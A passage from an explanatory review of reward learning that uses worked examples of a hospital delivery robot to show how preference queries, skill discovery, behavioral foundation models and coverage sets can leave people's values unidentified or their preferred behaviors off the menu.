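Every round on the menu is worth two points more to Ben than to Ada, so the gaps between rounds are the same for both. At β = 1, each picks the fast round over the medium one 88% of the time and the medium round over the slow one 73% of the time. Because their choice probabilities are identical, no number of additional queries about these rounds would tell them apart.

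The cause is that, on all three rounds in the menu, the number of pedestrians happens to be half the number of deliveries, minus one. Ben's extra point per delivery and his two-point penalty per pedestrian therefore cancel, leaving the same constant on every round. In the notation above, v is (1, 0, −2), which is orthogonal to both (2, 2, 1), the step from slow to medium, and (2, 0, 1), the step from medium to fast.

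Ada and Ben are two of infinitely many people who would give these answers. The weights (1 + t, −0.5, −2t) fit equally well for any number t. Ada has t = 0 and Ben has t = 1. Cass, with t = −1, doesn't care about deliveries and gains two points whenever the robot forces a pedestrian aside. The three rounds are worth 1, 2 and 4 points to her, with the same gaps as before.

One query comparing the fast and polite rounds is enough to distinguish Ada from Ben. Ada prefers the fast round by one point and Ben prefers the polite round by four, so even a hard comparison, which shows only which round each prefers, would distinguish them. With Boltzmann answers, Ada picks the polite round 27% of the time and Ben picks it 98% of the time. Adding the polite round to the menu provides a third independent direction, and because there are only three features, no difference in values remains hidden.

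Some additions help much less. For example, leaving the robot switched off, with totals of (0, 0, 0), also supplies the missing direction. But Ada prefers the slow round to no robot by three points and Ben by five, so Ada chooses it about 95% of the time and Ben about 99%. We would need many answers to detect that difference, and we could never detect it from hard comparisons.

Hard comparisons also reveal much less about the original menu. Call the weights on deliveries, noise and pedestrians a, b and c. The ranking of the three rounds tells us only that

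2a + 2b + c > 0 and 2a + c > 0

We can infer from Boltzmann answers that these sums equal 1 and 2, which fixes the weight on noise at −0.5. With hard comparisons, we cannot even tell whether a person dislikes noise. For example, someone with weights (1, 3, 0), who enjoys noise, values the rounds at 10, 18 and 20, and so ranks them exactly as Ada does.

Lotteries reveal more than hard comparisons but less than Boltzmann answers. Ada, Ben and Cass all find the medium round as good as a lottery with a one-in-three chance of the fast round and a two-in-three chance of the slow one. That gives the equation 2a + 4b + c = 0, and since 2a + c is positive, b must be negative. They therefore dislike noise, but we don't know by how many points. In the three-dimensional space of possible weights, hard comparisons leave a solid wedge, lotteries leave half of a flat plane, and Boltzmann answers leave a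 line.

### When an invisible difference matters

If the robot only ever does one of these three rounds, Ada and Ben can share it, as the nurse and the porter could. A learner that confuses Ada's values with Ben's will never make a bad choice from the menu.

The difference between Ada's and Ben's weights can matter as soon as the polite round becomes available. A learner that has settled on Ada's weights would keep running the fast round for Ben, who loses four points each time. Chen and Tan's result applies here, since the data contain no comparison that could correct the mistake.

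The behaviors must also keep producing the same results. Suppose that on crowded days each round forces twice as many pedestrians aside, so the totals become (4, 2, 2), (6, 4, 4) and (8, 4, 6). Ada's values don't change, and she still wants the fast round. Ben's values become 3, 2 and 2, so he wants the slow round. This can happen even when the menu is frozen, because the corridors can change while the robot's learned behaviors stay the same. Whether value differences cancel on real menus depends on how the system learned its behaviors.

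### Choosing for the worst case

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) begins with the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits all the answers. A reward function fits a hard comparison of two policies if, under it, the preferred policy earns at least as much on average as the other. It fits a Boltzmann comparison if the Boltzmann formula gives exactly the observed choice probability.

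Lazzati and Metelli observe that most methods take an arbitrary reward function from this set and proceed as though it were the true one. They propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. They call the loss that remains the uninformativeness of the answers for a given use:

uninformativeness = min over options x of [max over feasible rewards r of loss(r, x)]

When the task is to pick a behavior, the loss is the value of the best available behavior minus the value of the one chosen. Suppose we know the robot's owner has either Ada's weights or Ben's, and the polite round is now available.

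| Choice | Loss with Ada's weights | Loss with Ben's weights | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow round | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium round | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast round | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Polite round | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule selects the polite round, and the uninformativeness is 1. Running the polite round on a random 80% of days and the fast one on the rest would lower the worst loss to 0.8. Without the polite round, the fast round loses nothing in either case, and the uninformativeness is zero. So the same answers are enough to choose from the old menu but not from the larger one.

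The rule's choice depends on which owners we consider possible. If we include Cass, the polite round is worth −2 to her and the fast round 4, so choosing the polite round could lose her six points. The fast round's worst loss is still four, so the rule now selects the fast round. Nothing in the answers rules Cass out. We exclude her because we know from outside the menu that few people enjoy seeing pedestrians shoved aside. If we allowed every value of t, the possible losses would have no limit. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1, but the choice of bounds can then affect the decision.

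Another objection is that the worst case may be unlikely. If nine owners in ten are like Ada, the polite round loses 0.9 points on average and the fast round only 0.4. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over reward functions. Someone with good evidence about how common each type of owner is would do better to use it.

They illustrated their approach with a simulated person who assigned values to three kinds of object on a road. The task was to estimate how much this person preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including two comparisons between policies, left anything from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so the feedback did not establish which policy the person preferred. For this task, the rule picks the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward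 function could have produced an error of 1.64.

### Asking about the same menu in several environments

We can also learn about Ben from the crowded day that caused trouble for him. The invisible differences are the multiples of (1, 0, −2) on a quiet day and the multiples of (1, 0, −1) on a crowded day. Only a difference of zero is invisible on both, so Boltzmann answers from the two kinds of day identify all three weights without any new behavior. Even one hard comparison between the slow and fast rounds on a crowded day would separate Ada from Ben.

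Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity whenever each provides information the other lacks. They found that most kinds of data from a single environment have similar gaps, and recommended using several environments.

Most of the theory on this concerns demonstrations, where an expert shows the learner what to do, rather than preference queries. In one case from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), one agent's behavior confines two unknown numbers in the reward function to a line. A second agent in different circumstances gives another line, and unless the lines are parallel, the point where they cross determines both numbers.

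In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Demonstrations in any one environment then reveal the weights only along certain directions, no matter how many are collected. Their learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate, then requests each demonstration from the environment expected to be most informative about directions that earlier data left uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

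With n rounds of demonstrations, the remaining loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to other environments, but with an added error that more demonstrations cannot remove. The guarantees assume that the expert behaves almost optimally, with a known tendency to err. For preference queries, the same strategy would mean showing Ben the robot on a crowded day once queries about quiet days provided no new information.

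Some values cannot be recovered from behavior in any environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers features of the world that change regardless of what the agent does. Suppose the robot cannot affect the temperature of a ward. Whether a nurse loves or hates warm wards, her preference adds the same amount to the value of every behavior, so no number of experts would reveal it. The missing preference starts to matter if the hospital buys a robot that can adjust the thermostat. The paper also shows that rewards are easier to identify if we assume they depend on only a few features, but this helps only if those are the features people care about.

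In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that combining environments reduces ambiguity, but doubt that anyone could remove it completely outside very narrow domains.

### Richer answers

We could also keep the menu and the environment as they are and ask for ratings instead of choices. If Ada and Ben rated the three rounds by their true values, Ada would report 3, 4 and 6, Ben would report 5, 6 and 8, and we could solve for all their weights. But this works only if both mean the same thing by zero. People who rate things out of ten choose their own zero, and if Ben reports every value two points lower, his ratings match Ada's. We could define zero as the value of having no robot, but then each rating is a comparison with an extra item.

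Shorter clips are more promising. A few seconds of the fast round might show only the robot forcing a pedestrian aside. If the alternative is a clip in which nothing happens, Ada picks each half the time, while Ben picks the uneventful one 88% of the time. The robot still has only three behaviors, but cutting them into clips separates what happens to pedestrians from deliveries. This is the advantage of clips over complete runs in Theorem 3.8, and it requires people to judge a clip by what happens in it, without guessing what the robot did before or after.

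People can also describe their values directly. Lazzati and Metelli's method accepts almost any statement that narrows down the reward function. Ben might tell us that one pedestrian forced aside cancels out one delivery. Of all the weights that fit his choices, only his own satisfy that statement. But Ben has to know how he weighs pedestrians against deliveries, and many people could say which of two rounds they prefer without being able to say how many deliveries make up for one pedestrian forced aside.

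In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons with four possible answers: better, worse, equal and incomparable. A person might find two options incomparable because each is better on a different objective, such as when one is faster and the other is safer. Their model computes the gap between the options on each objective. A larger total gap makes "better" or "worse" more likely, and a wider spread between the gaps makes "incomparable" more likely.

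Letting people answer that they cannot compare two options can expose a cancellation that ordinary choices hide. Suppose Ben treats service and safety as separate objectives. When he moves from the medium round to the fast one, he gains four points of service and loses two points of safety. Ada gains two points of service and loses nothing. Both gain two points in total, but Ben's service and safety differences are further apart, so he more often answers that he cannot compare the rounds.

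Drago and colleagues proved that sufficiently varied comparisons identify a person's total value for every option. With two objectives, we cannot tell from the answers which objective is which or how strongly they conflict in absolute terms. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the same answers. To be sufficiently varied, comparisons involving k features must include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences in feature totals. That minimum is six for this robot, and the three rounds supply only three.

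On the robot's menu, people with different values can still give the same answers. Someone could have Ada's overall weights but also be torn because every delivery takes up staff time. For each delivery, she adds two points for service and subtracts one for staff time. She also subtracts half a point for each noisy minute. For every pair of rounds on the menu, her gaps on the two objectives are the same as Ben's, so she gives all four answers as often as he does, even though the polite round is worth 5 points to her and 12 to him.

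## What theory says about menus learned without a reward

One query about the polite round would have told Ada and Ben apart, but their robot had never learned that round. When a system learns its behaviors before anyone states a goal, the training objective determines which behaviors are on the menu.

### How skill discovery works

Skill discovery trains an agent to acquire many distinct behaviors without a reward function. In the approach that *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) describes as common, the agent runs one skill at a time and scores well if an observer could tell from the states it visits which skill it is running. (A state is the technical term for a situation.) The score is the mutual information between skills and states:

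I(s; z) = average of [log ρ(s | z) − log ρ(s)]

Here z is a skill, ρ(s | z) is the share of time the skill spends in state s, and ρ(s) is that share averaged over all skills. The first term is high when a skill keeps returning to the same few states. Subtracting the second term favors states the other skills rarely visit.

Suppose a hospital robot moves among three rooms and can take four routes. Nobody has asked Dina or Eli anything yet, but Dina loses five points for every hour the robot spends in the storeroom, and Eli gains ten for every hour it spends in the ward.

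| Route | Time in ward | Time in lobby | Time in storeroom | Value per hour to Dina | Value per hour to Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward route | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.5 | 8 |
| Lobby route | 10% | 80% | 10% | −0.5 | 1 |
| Storeroom route | 10% | 10% | 80% | −4 | 1 |
| Front route | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 5 |

The score is highest, at about 0.46, when the robot runs each of the first three routes a third of the time and never runs the front route. Someone who finds the robot in the ward can then guess that it is on the ward route and be right 80% of the time. If the robot ran all four routes equally often, the same guess would be right only 53% of the time, and the score would fall to 0.43. So the robot does not learn the front route, which is the only one that avoids the storeroom and the one Dina would want.

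### Skills at the corners of a shape

Eysenbach and colleagues showed that such omissions are normal. They treat each behavior as a point, with each coordinate giving the share of time the behavior spends in one state. The robot can also mix its routes, so its possible behaviors fill a four-sided shape with the routes at the corners. With more states, the shape becomes a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in many dimensions.

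If the value of a behavior is a weighted sum of its coordinates, some corner is at least as good as every other point. Each corner is the best choice under some reward function. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the skills with the highest mutual information lie at corners, because maximizing this objective pushes the skills as far as possible from their average. Every skill learned this way is therefore the best behavior for some set of values.

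However, there are usually far more corners than skills. All the learned skills must be equally far from their average, so each skill adds an equation that the average and the common distance must satisfy. With n states, the average is specified by n − 1 numbers and the distance by one more, so n skills give enough equations to determine both. The objective therefore yields at most n distinct skills, unless extra corners happen to lie at exactly the same distance. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power n. With ten states and four actions, that is ten skills for as many as 1,048,576 corners.

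Asking the algorithm for more skills does not help, since it only produces copies of those it already has. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried two repairs. When they included the agent's actions in the objective, the algorithm still found only three of six corners in one of their examples. Training a separate behavior for each combination of state and action also missed optimal behaviors. In the hospital, rewarding the robot for one room at a time would produce the same three routes as before.

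On the positive side, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the average of the discovered skills is the best worst-case starting point for further training on a reward function supplied later. During that training, the agent changes how it divides its time among the states to get more reward, but incurs a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution. Starting from the average minimizes the sum of lost reward and this penalty under the reward function that is hardest for the agent to adapt to.

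This is because maximizing mutual information is equivalent to finding the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest behavior. For the hospital robot, that point is equal time in each room. Measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in the proof, the three learned routes are each 0.46 away from that point, and the missing front route is 0.41 away. So skill discovery leaves out Dina's route but gives a good starting point for learning it.

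The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly and exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of later learning idealized, since it ignores how the agent would collect data or update its policy. The result also doesn't help someone who has to choose from a frozen menu, where no later learning happens.

### Newer objectives

*Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (Durugkar, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) points out another weakness of mutual information. Two skills can be perfectly distinguishable while ending up in almost the same place. A robot that learned to stop one centimeter to the left or one centimeter to the right would satisfy the objective.

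Many newer methods reward distance instead. In the version that *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) sets out, the agent learns a map m that places each state at a point, and each skill z is a direction on the map. Moving from state s to s′ earns

(m(s′) − m(s)) · z

where the distance between two successive points on the map cannot exceed a chosen distance between the states themselves. The agent therefore has a reason to keep going after its skills are already easy to tell apart.

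Someone has to choose that distance, and the choice affects the menu. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* reports that ordinary physical distance led robots to learn easy changes, such as waving an arm, when researchers wanted them to move an object. One later method gave more weight to changes that are hard to control, and *Language Guided Skill Discovery* measures how different two states are when described in words. Both are sensible ways to get more useful skills, but before anyone has answered a query, they already assume which differences people will care about.

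In 2021 Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no algorithm that finds a behavior for every corner. In *Task Adaptation from Skills* (2024), Yang, Zhou and colleagues proposed one based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method finds corners by repeatedly maximizing a projected version of this distance between skills. In theory, it can discover every behavior that might be optimal. But if there are a million corners, a complete menu has a million behaviors, which would be hard to train or ask people about.

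### Containing the best behavior and identifying the reward

A menu can contain the behavior a person would like best without letting us identify her reward function, and the reverse is also possible.

Skill discovery gave the hospital robot a menu with the ward, lobby and storeroom routes. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, Dina is indifferent between the ward and lobby routes, and picks either over the storeroom route 97% of the time. By the orthogonality test, the only invisible difference on this menu is adding the same number of points to every room, which never changes which behavior is best for this robot. With enough answers, we would know everything about Dina's values for the three rooms that could matter here. We could also work out that she would prefer a robot that stays out of the storeroom. But the frozen menu has no such route, so she loses half a point every hour however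 many questions she answers.

Now suppose the menu has only the storeroom and front routes. Dina and Eli each pick the front route 98% of the time, because it is worth four points more than the storeroom route to both of them. The front route is Dina's favorite, but Eli's is the ward route, which would give him three more points an hour than the front route. Because they choose at the same rate, their answers cannot show that the menu is missing Eli's favorite but not Dina's. A menu with just the front route would still contain Dina's favorite, but there would be no choices to ask about.

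Skill discovery can produce menus this small. Eysenbach and colleagues give a three-state example in which maximizing mutual information produces only two distinct skills.

Larger menus are often better at identifying rewards than at containing the best behavior. If skill discovery finds ten skills for ten states, and the differences between the skills are independent, Boltzmann answers can reveal every difference in value between states. But the skills occupy only ten of what may be a million corners, so the best behavior may be missing. This menu would help a developer who plans to retrain the system after people have answered. Someone who has to live with one of the ten skills would be better served by a menu that includes her favorite, even if her choice didn't reveal why she preferred it.

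### How a task vector selects a behavior

Behavioral foundation models avoid a short list of skills by learning a continuous family of behaviors. The model first describes each state s by a list of d numbers, its state features f(s). A task vector z gives a weight to each feature, and so defines a reward function

r_z(s) = f(s) · z

During training, the model draws many task vectors and learns an approximately optimal behavior for each one. When someone later supplies a reward function r, the usual method finds the task vector whose weighted sum comes closest to it:

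z = [average of f(s) f(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ × [average of f(s) r(s)]

The averages are over states in a dataset, and the formula is ordinary least-squares regression. The model then runs the behavior it learned for z. In forward-backward models, which learn the features and the behaviors together, the formula can be simpler. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward in each state by a learned list of numbers for that state and averages the results.

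Two reward functions get the same task vector whenever the difference between them is uncorrelated with every feature, meaning that

average of f(s) × (r₁(s) − r₂(s)) = 0

The model then runs the same behavior for both reward functions, even if we know them exactly. Suppose the hospital's model has only two features, one for being in the ward and one for being anywhere else, and its data cover the three rooms equally. Dina's reward of −5 in the storeroom becomes −2.5 everywhere outside the ward. A colleague who loses five points for each hour in the lobby, and doesn't care about the storeroom, gets the same task vector. The model sends the robot on the ward route for both people. No route is better for the colleague, but Dina would prefer the front route.

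People's answers did not reveal the differences discussed in the last section. This loss comes later, when the model converts a reward function into a behavior, so better queries cannot prevent it. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a reward function uncorrelated with all the features becomes zero everywhere, so the task vector contains no information about what the person wants.

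The number of features limits how many reward functions the model can represent exactly. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) notes that the guarantee of optimal behavior covers only a d-dimensional family of rewards, where d is the number of features. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that an exact forward-backward model needs at least one dimension for every combination of state and action. With fewer dimensions, the model's estimates of the best achievable value are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some reward functions. An exact model for a robot with continuous movements would need infinitely many dimensions.

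These are worst cases, and the average case looks better. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that replacing a reward function with its closest match among the features works best on average if rewards are white noise, meaning that the reward in one state is unrelated to the reward in any other. Human values are unlikely to be like that, since someone who dislikes loud sounds in one corridor probably dislikes them in the next.

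Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asked which features give the best average performance on rewards the features cannot represent exactly. The same features were best for reaching a random goal, for random rewards everywhere, and for a few rewards scattered at random. This suggests that a good general-purpose choice of features exists, at least when the model stays close to an existing policy, which the proof assumes. But a particular person's values may not fit any of these three statistical families of tasks.

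### Better behaviors in the same frozen model

We could not tell whether the frozen model of Yang, Hsu and colleagues scored poorly at steering a point to a goal because it lacked a good behavior or because the search failed to find one. Two papers have studied this question with frozen behaviors and a known reward function. In both, the models often contained better behaviors than those the standard formula found.

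Sikchi and colleagues tested four models on 64 simulated tasks. They left each model's behaviors unchanged and searched for a better task vector by trying out behaviors and observing the true reward. This improved performance by 10% to 40% within a few tens of attempts. Their more reliable search method has to reset the simulator to arbitrary states, which would be difficult with a physical robot.

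To find the cause, they ran another search using the model's own approximation of the reward instead of the true reward. For some models, even this improved on the original behavior, so training had not produced the best behavior for every task vector. Searching with the true reward consistently did better still, which means that errors in the approximation also contributed. The searches sometimes reached similar scores with quite different task vectors, so it would be a mistake to treat the vector a search finds as a description of what someone values.

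Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain how regression can go wrong. If only a few states are highly rewarding, the formula mostly fits the many states that are not. It may then rate some poor states above good ones, even though its average error is small. They also proved that

loss in value ≤ (difference in states visited) × (largest error in the reward)

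The difference is between the behavior the model runs and the best one. The loss is zero if either factor is zero, so an inaccurate reward function can still lead to the right behavior. If we overestimated Dina's dislike of the storeroom tenfold, we would still choose the front route for her.

Tu and colleagues therefore adjust the task vector to keep highly rewarding states above the rest while staying close to the regression's answer. Their method improved 42 of 45 humanoid tasks and needed no new experience in the environment. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, it raised average success from 28.7% to 35.1%. The two search methods of Sikchi and colleagues reached 20.8% and 27.7% with 20 attempts per task, so trial-and-error search does not always beat the simple formula.

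Adding features does not reliably solve the problem either. When Tu and colleagues increased the number of features on one maze task but kept the number of reward samples fixed, success with regression fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500. Their adjusted task vectors succeeded 79.6% of the time with 500 features, so the larger model had learned good behaviors that regression failed to find.

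Both groups started from known reward functions. A learner with only people's answers would also have to infer the reward, and errors at either step could keep it from finding a good behavior.

Sometimes the good behaviors are missing from the menu. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that when a forward-backward model has few dimensions and its data cover few of the relevant situations, it tends to collapse to a few behaviors that perform poorly on the tasks people care about. Collapse also limits what we can learn from preferences. If a thousand task vectors produce only three different behaviors, Boltzmann answers about complete behaviors reveal at most two directions of value.

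They addressed this in a simulated humanoid by also training the model to imitate recordings of human movement. The model produced human-like behaviors and outperformed other methods that learn without a reward. As with BFM-Zero, the menu was no longer independent of human preferences, because the recordings had influenced it. The same model gained the most from the searches of Sikchi and colleagues, who suggest that training it to imitate human movement may have made it harder for the standard formula to find the best behavior.

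Training can also be unstable. In a forward-backward model, the features and the behaviors depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues trained one in a world with three states, and it had not reached the correct solution after 100,000 steps. A simpler version, which learns its features from one fixed behavior, matched its own target almost exactly and performed 24% better on average on larger tasks. But it improves on the fixed behavior only once, so it can miss behaviors that require several rounds of improvement.

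### Coverage sets

Multi-objective reinforcement learning starts by naming what might matter, such as deliveries and quiet, and leaves open only how much weight each objective gets. The aim is to learn a convex coverage set, a set of behaviors that includes a best one for every possible choice of weights. With φ(x) again standing for feature totals, the condition is that for every list of weights w

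best w · φ(x) in the set = best w · φ(x) among all possible behaviors

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) gives an algorithm for building such a set. In the example of the nurse and the porter's robot, assume that A, B and C are the best behaviors the robot could learn. A makes 10 deliveries an hour with 4 noisy minutes, B makes 8 with 1, and C makes 6 with none.

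The algorithm first trains with all the weight on deliveries and finds A, then with all the weight on quiet and finds C. A and C tie when one noisy minute offsets one delivery, so the algorithm trains with those weights and finds B, which is better than both. B ties with A when a noisy minute offsets two thirds of a delivery, and with C when it offsets two deliveries. Training at these two ties finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops. It only needs to check ties because the largest possible improvement over the behaviors already found is always at one of them.

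Alegre and colleagues proved that a complete set contains an optimal behavior for any new weights, with no further training. If each training run comes within some margin of the best behavior, the final set does too. They also found that switching between learned behaviors from one step to the next can fill gaps in an unfinished set. In a submarine game with a tradeoff between treasure and time, three learned behaviors were enough to reproduce the whole coverage set.

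Everyone whose values fit the formula is guaranteed a favorite on the menu. But their choice does not identify their weights, because everyone who counts a noisy minute as less than two thirds of a delivery picks A.

Even when the robot stays the same, the guarantee does not cover two cases. The first is a person whose values are not a weighted sum. Suppose the robot could also make seven deliveries with 0.7 noisy minutes. No weights make this behavior the best, so the algorithm would leave it out. But someone who wants as many deliveries as possible with less than 0.8 minutes of noise in every hour would prefer it to all the others.

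The menu can also leave out the behavior someone wants most because that person cares about something the designers did not name. The designers could try to avoid this by making time in each state a separate objective. But Alegre and colleagues show that building a coverage set is then the same problem as finding every corner in the analysis of Eysenbach and colleagues, and the number of behaviors can grow exponentially. A short list of objectives keeps the set manageable, but the omission can still happen. If the designers of Ada and Ben's robot had named only deliveries and noise, the polite round would not be in the coverage set, because the fast round makes one more delivery with the same noise.

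## Experiments with agents that ask before, during or after learning

Researchers have tried collecting feedback before an agent learns its behaviors (using recorded data), during the learning, and afterward. Earlier feedback can put better behaviors on the menu. For example, someone watching Ada and Ben's robot in training could have objected to the shoving while the robot could still learn a polite round. But earlier feedback also lets the first people who answer decide what everyone else can choose from.

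### Feedback after learning

Mu and colleagues' labelers made more mistakes when two clips had similar scores. Their system, S-EPOA, is designed to avoid such comparisons. A simulated robot first learns a range of skills without a reward. The system then estimates how well each skill would do under the reward function it has inferred so far. It favors queries that pair skills with very different estimates, as long as its reward models also disagree about the likely answer. The usual approach chooses queries by disagreement alone. Mu and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this tends to select pairs of nearly equal value.

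Researchers tested S-EPOA on four locomotion tasks and three robot arm tasks, such as opening a door. A program that knew the true scores answered the queries, up to 2,000 for each locomotion task and 30,000 for each arm task. At the noisiest setting, it answered at random whenever two scores differed by less than 30% of the recent average. At that setting, it could tell the options apart in 48% of S-EPOA's queries about a running cheetah robot, compared with 33% under the usual approach. The difference was smaller for a running four-legged robot, at 29% compared with 25%. S-EPOA beat four rival methods in most environments. With 500 answers, it scored 444 and a rival called SURF scored 404. With 2,000 answers, the scores were 507 and 488.

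Easy questions can make values harder to recover. Under Boltzmann choice, the size of a preference is estimated from errors, so if someone picks the better item 99% of the time, measuring the preference takes about 20 times as many answers as it would at 73%. Which questions the system asks also depends on what it has already inferred. Suppose its reward function counts deliveries and ignores pedestrians. It would then rate the fast and polite rounds almost equally, so it would have less reason to ask the one question that would separate Ada from Ben.

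S-EPOA's menu can also change during training. The system picks the best of 50 sampled skills and keeps training as answers come in, so the final behavior may be one the robot had not learned when the questions began. The scores show that a varied set of skills is a good starting point for learning a task, but they don't show whether any of the original skills was good enough by itself.

OpTI-BFM, the method in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, leaves the behaviors frozen. It receives a numerical reward at every step, which is much more informative than the answer to a preference query. The method keeps track of which task vectors fit the rewards so far, finds the vector and behavior that together give the highest predicted return, and runs that behavior. If the behavior earns less than predicted, the new rewards help rule out that vector.

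The researchers tested OpTI-BFM on 12 tasks that were not used in pre-training, four each for a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. After five runs of 1,000 steps, OpTI-BFM performed as well as the standard regression formula did with 50,000 labeled states. That is much less feedback, but the standard formula often misses good behaviors in a frozen model, so matching it doesn't show that OpTI-BFM found the best behavior on the menu.

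In another test, the researchers gradually changed the walker's target speed during one long run. OpTI-BFM followed the change if it gave less weight to older rewards, so a frozen menu can serve someone whose wishes change, at least when only the desired speed changes. However, a person would have to supply a number for each of several thousand steps. Yang, Hsu and colleagues came closer to asking people what they prefer. They used pairwise preferences to search a frozen model, but a program supplied the answers.

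### Feedback during learning

In *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023) argue for human guidance while skills are still forming, because a cooking robot that learns many different things to do with a kitchen knife might learn to hurt someone. Their system infers a reward function from pairwise preferences, then learns distinct skills within the region of states that score above a threshold.

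The first experiment used a simulated room, where a program supplied preferences for positions near the top right corner. Ordinary skill discovery spread the agent's skills across the whole room, while the new system sent them all toward that corner. This test supplied the true reward and assumed that the agent had already explored everywhere. In a harder version, the system had to explore and infer the reward from preferences, and it collected more reward than two other exploration methods. In another experiment, a simulated cheetah trained with a program that supplied preferences for moving backward learned to run backward at various speeds.

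An agent can reach a good place in a bad way, for example by delivering a glass of water balanced on its back. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, therefore applied the preferences to the whole route. Their system, HaSD, trains each skill on

total reward = skill-discovery reward + α × inferred preference reward

where α sets how strongly the skills follow the preferences. In a room with four hazardous areas, a program answered ten sessions of 128 queries, preferring routes that went far from the start and avoided the hazards. The researchers then trained a controller to reach random goals by combining the skills, without telling it about the hazards.

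With HaSD's skills, the controller reached 98.5% of the goals at an average safety cost of 6.7. With skills from LSD, the unguided method that HaSD extends, it reached 99.5% at a safety cost of 12.0. With skills from a third method, which put the preferences first and added variety afterward, it reached only 69% at a safety cost of 3.9. Following the preferences more closely made the skills safer but less useful for new goals.

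Feedback can also add behaviors that people care about. In another room, the program's feedback favored routes on which the robot pushed a box far from its starting point. With all five kinds of robot, HaSD's skills moved the box to more places than LSD's did.

HaSD needs many answers, and with only 40 its skills were about as unsafe as LSD's. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) worked with 40 labels on most tasks, and 100 when the robot had only camera images. The labeler rates a single clip as good, neutral or bad instead of comparing two clips. COLLIE learns a map on which states a few steps apart are close together, and rates each unlabeled state by its distance from the labeled ones. It then multiplies the skill-discovery reward by this rating, so the agent gets little reward for moving through bad states.

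In one task, a program rated everything bad except a wedge to the north that made up a quarter of the ground. The researchers divided the ground into squares and scored each method by the number of safe squares its skills visited minus the number of unsafe ones. With a simulated four-legged robot, COLLIE scored 1,333, while METRA, the unguided method it builds on, scored −1,426. About 97% of the squares COLLIE visited were safe, compared with 20% for METRA. From these averages, we estimate that COLLIE's skills covered about 1,400 squares in the north and 40 elsewhere, while METRA's covered about 500 in the north and 1,900 elsewhere. The feedback nearly tripled coverage of the north and removed almost all behavior outside it from the menu.

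Labels can remove behaviors that nobody objected to. In another task, the program rated only four round holes as bad. COLLIE's skills went around each hole and then continued in the same direction, so they never reached the ground directly behind it. Neither ideal guidance nor doubling the number of dimensions used to describe skills helped. Luan and colleagues attribute this to METRA, which rewards traveling far in a chosen direction and has no separate incentive to explore. On this task, COLLIE's net score of 1,149 was slightly below METRA's 1,179, although a larger share of the squares COLLIE visited were safe.

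Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, replaced ratings with labels. In their system, SRSD, the labeler labels a clip by the kind of behavior it shows, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. SRSD reserves an equal share of its skills for each kind. The researchers proved that as the number of kinds grows, a comparison becomes less likely to provide information about a relevant kind, but a label does not become less likely to do so.

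The test used a room with between 2 and 16 target sectors. With four or more sectors, skills learned from preferences covered them much less well, while SRSD covered them more evenly. On tasks with four simulated robots, SRSD with 1,400 program-generated labels generally beat earlier methods after further training. Without further training, its advantage over HaSD was too small to be statistically clear.

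Names make it easier to put different kinds of behavior on the menu, but they contain little information about values. We can't learn from a clip labeled "running" whether someone prefers running to jumping, or by how much. A developer would still need to ask people afterward which behaviors they prefer.

### Feedback before learning

An agent can also learn skills from recordings, which people can judge first. In *Skill Preferences*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) mixed 601 recordings of a simulated robot arm working expertly in a kitchen with 601 of it moving at random. A program labeled 120 of them as structured or noisy. Their system, SkiP, learned from these labels to recognize structured recordings and gave those more weight when learning skills.

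SkiP then used a second set of preferences, again from a program, to train the robot on six tasks made up of steps such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. On five of the six, SkiP eventually matched a method that had only expert recordings and the true reward.

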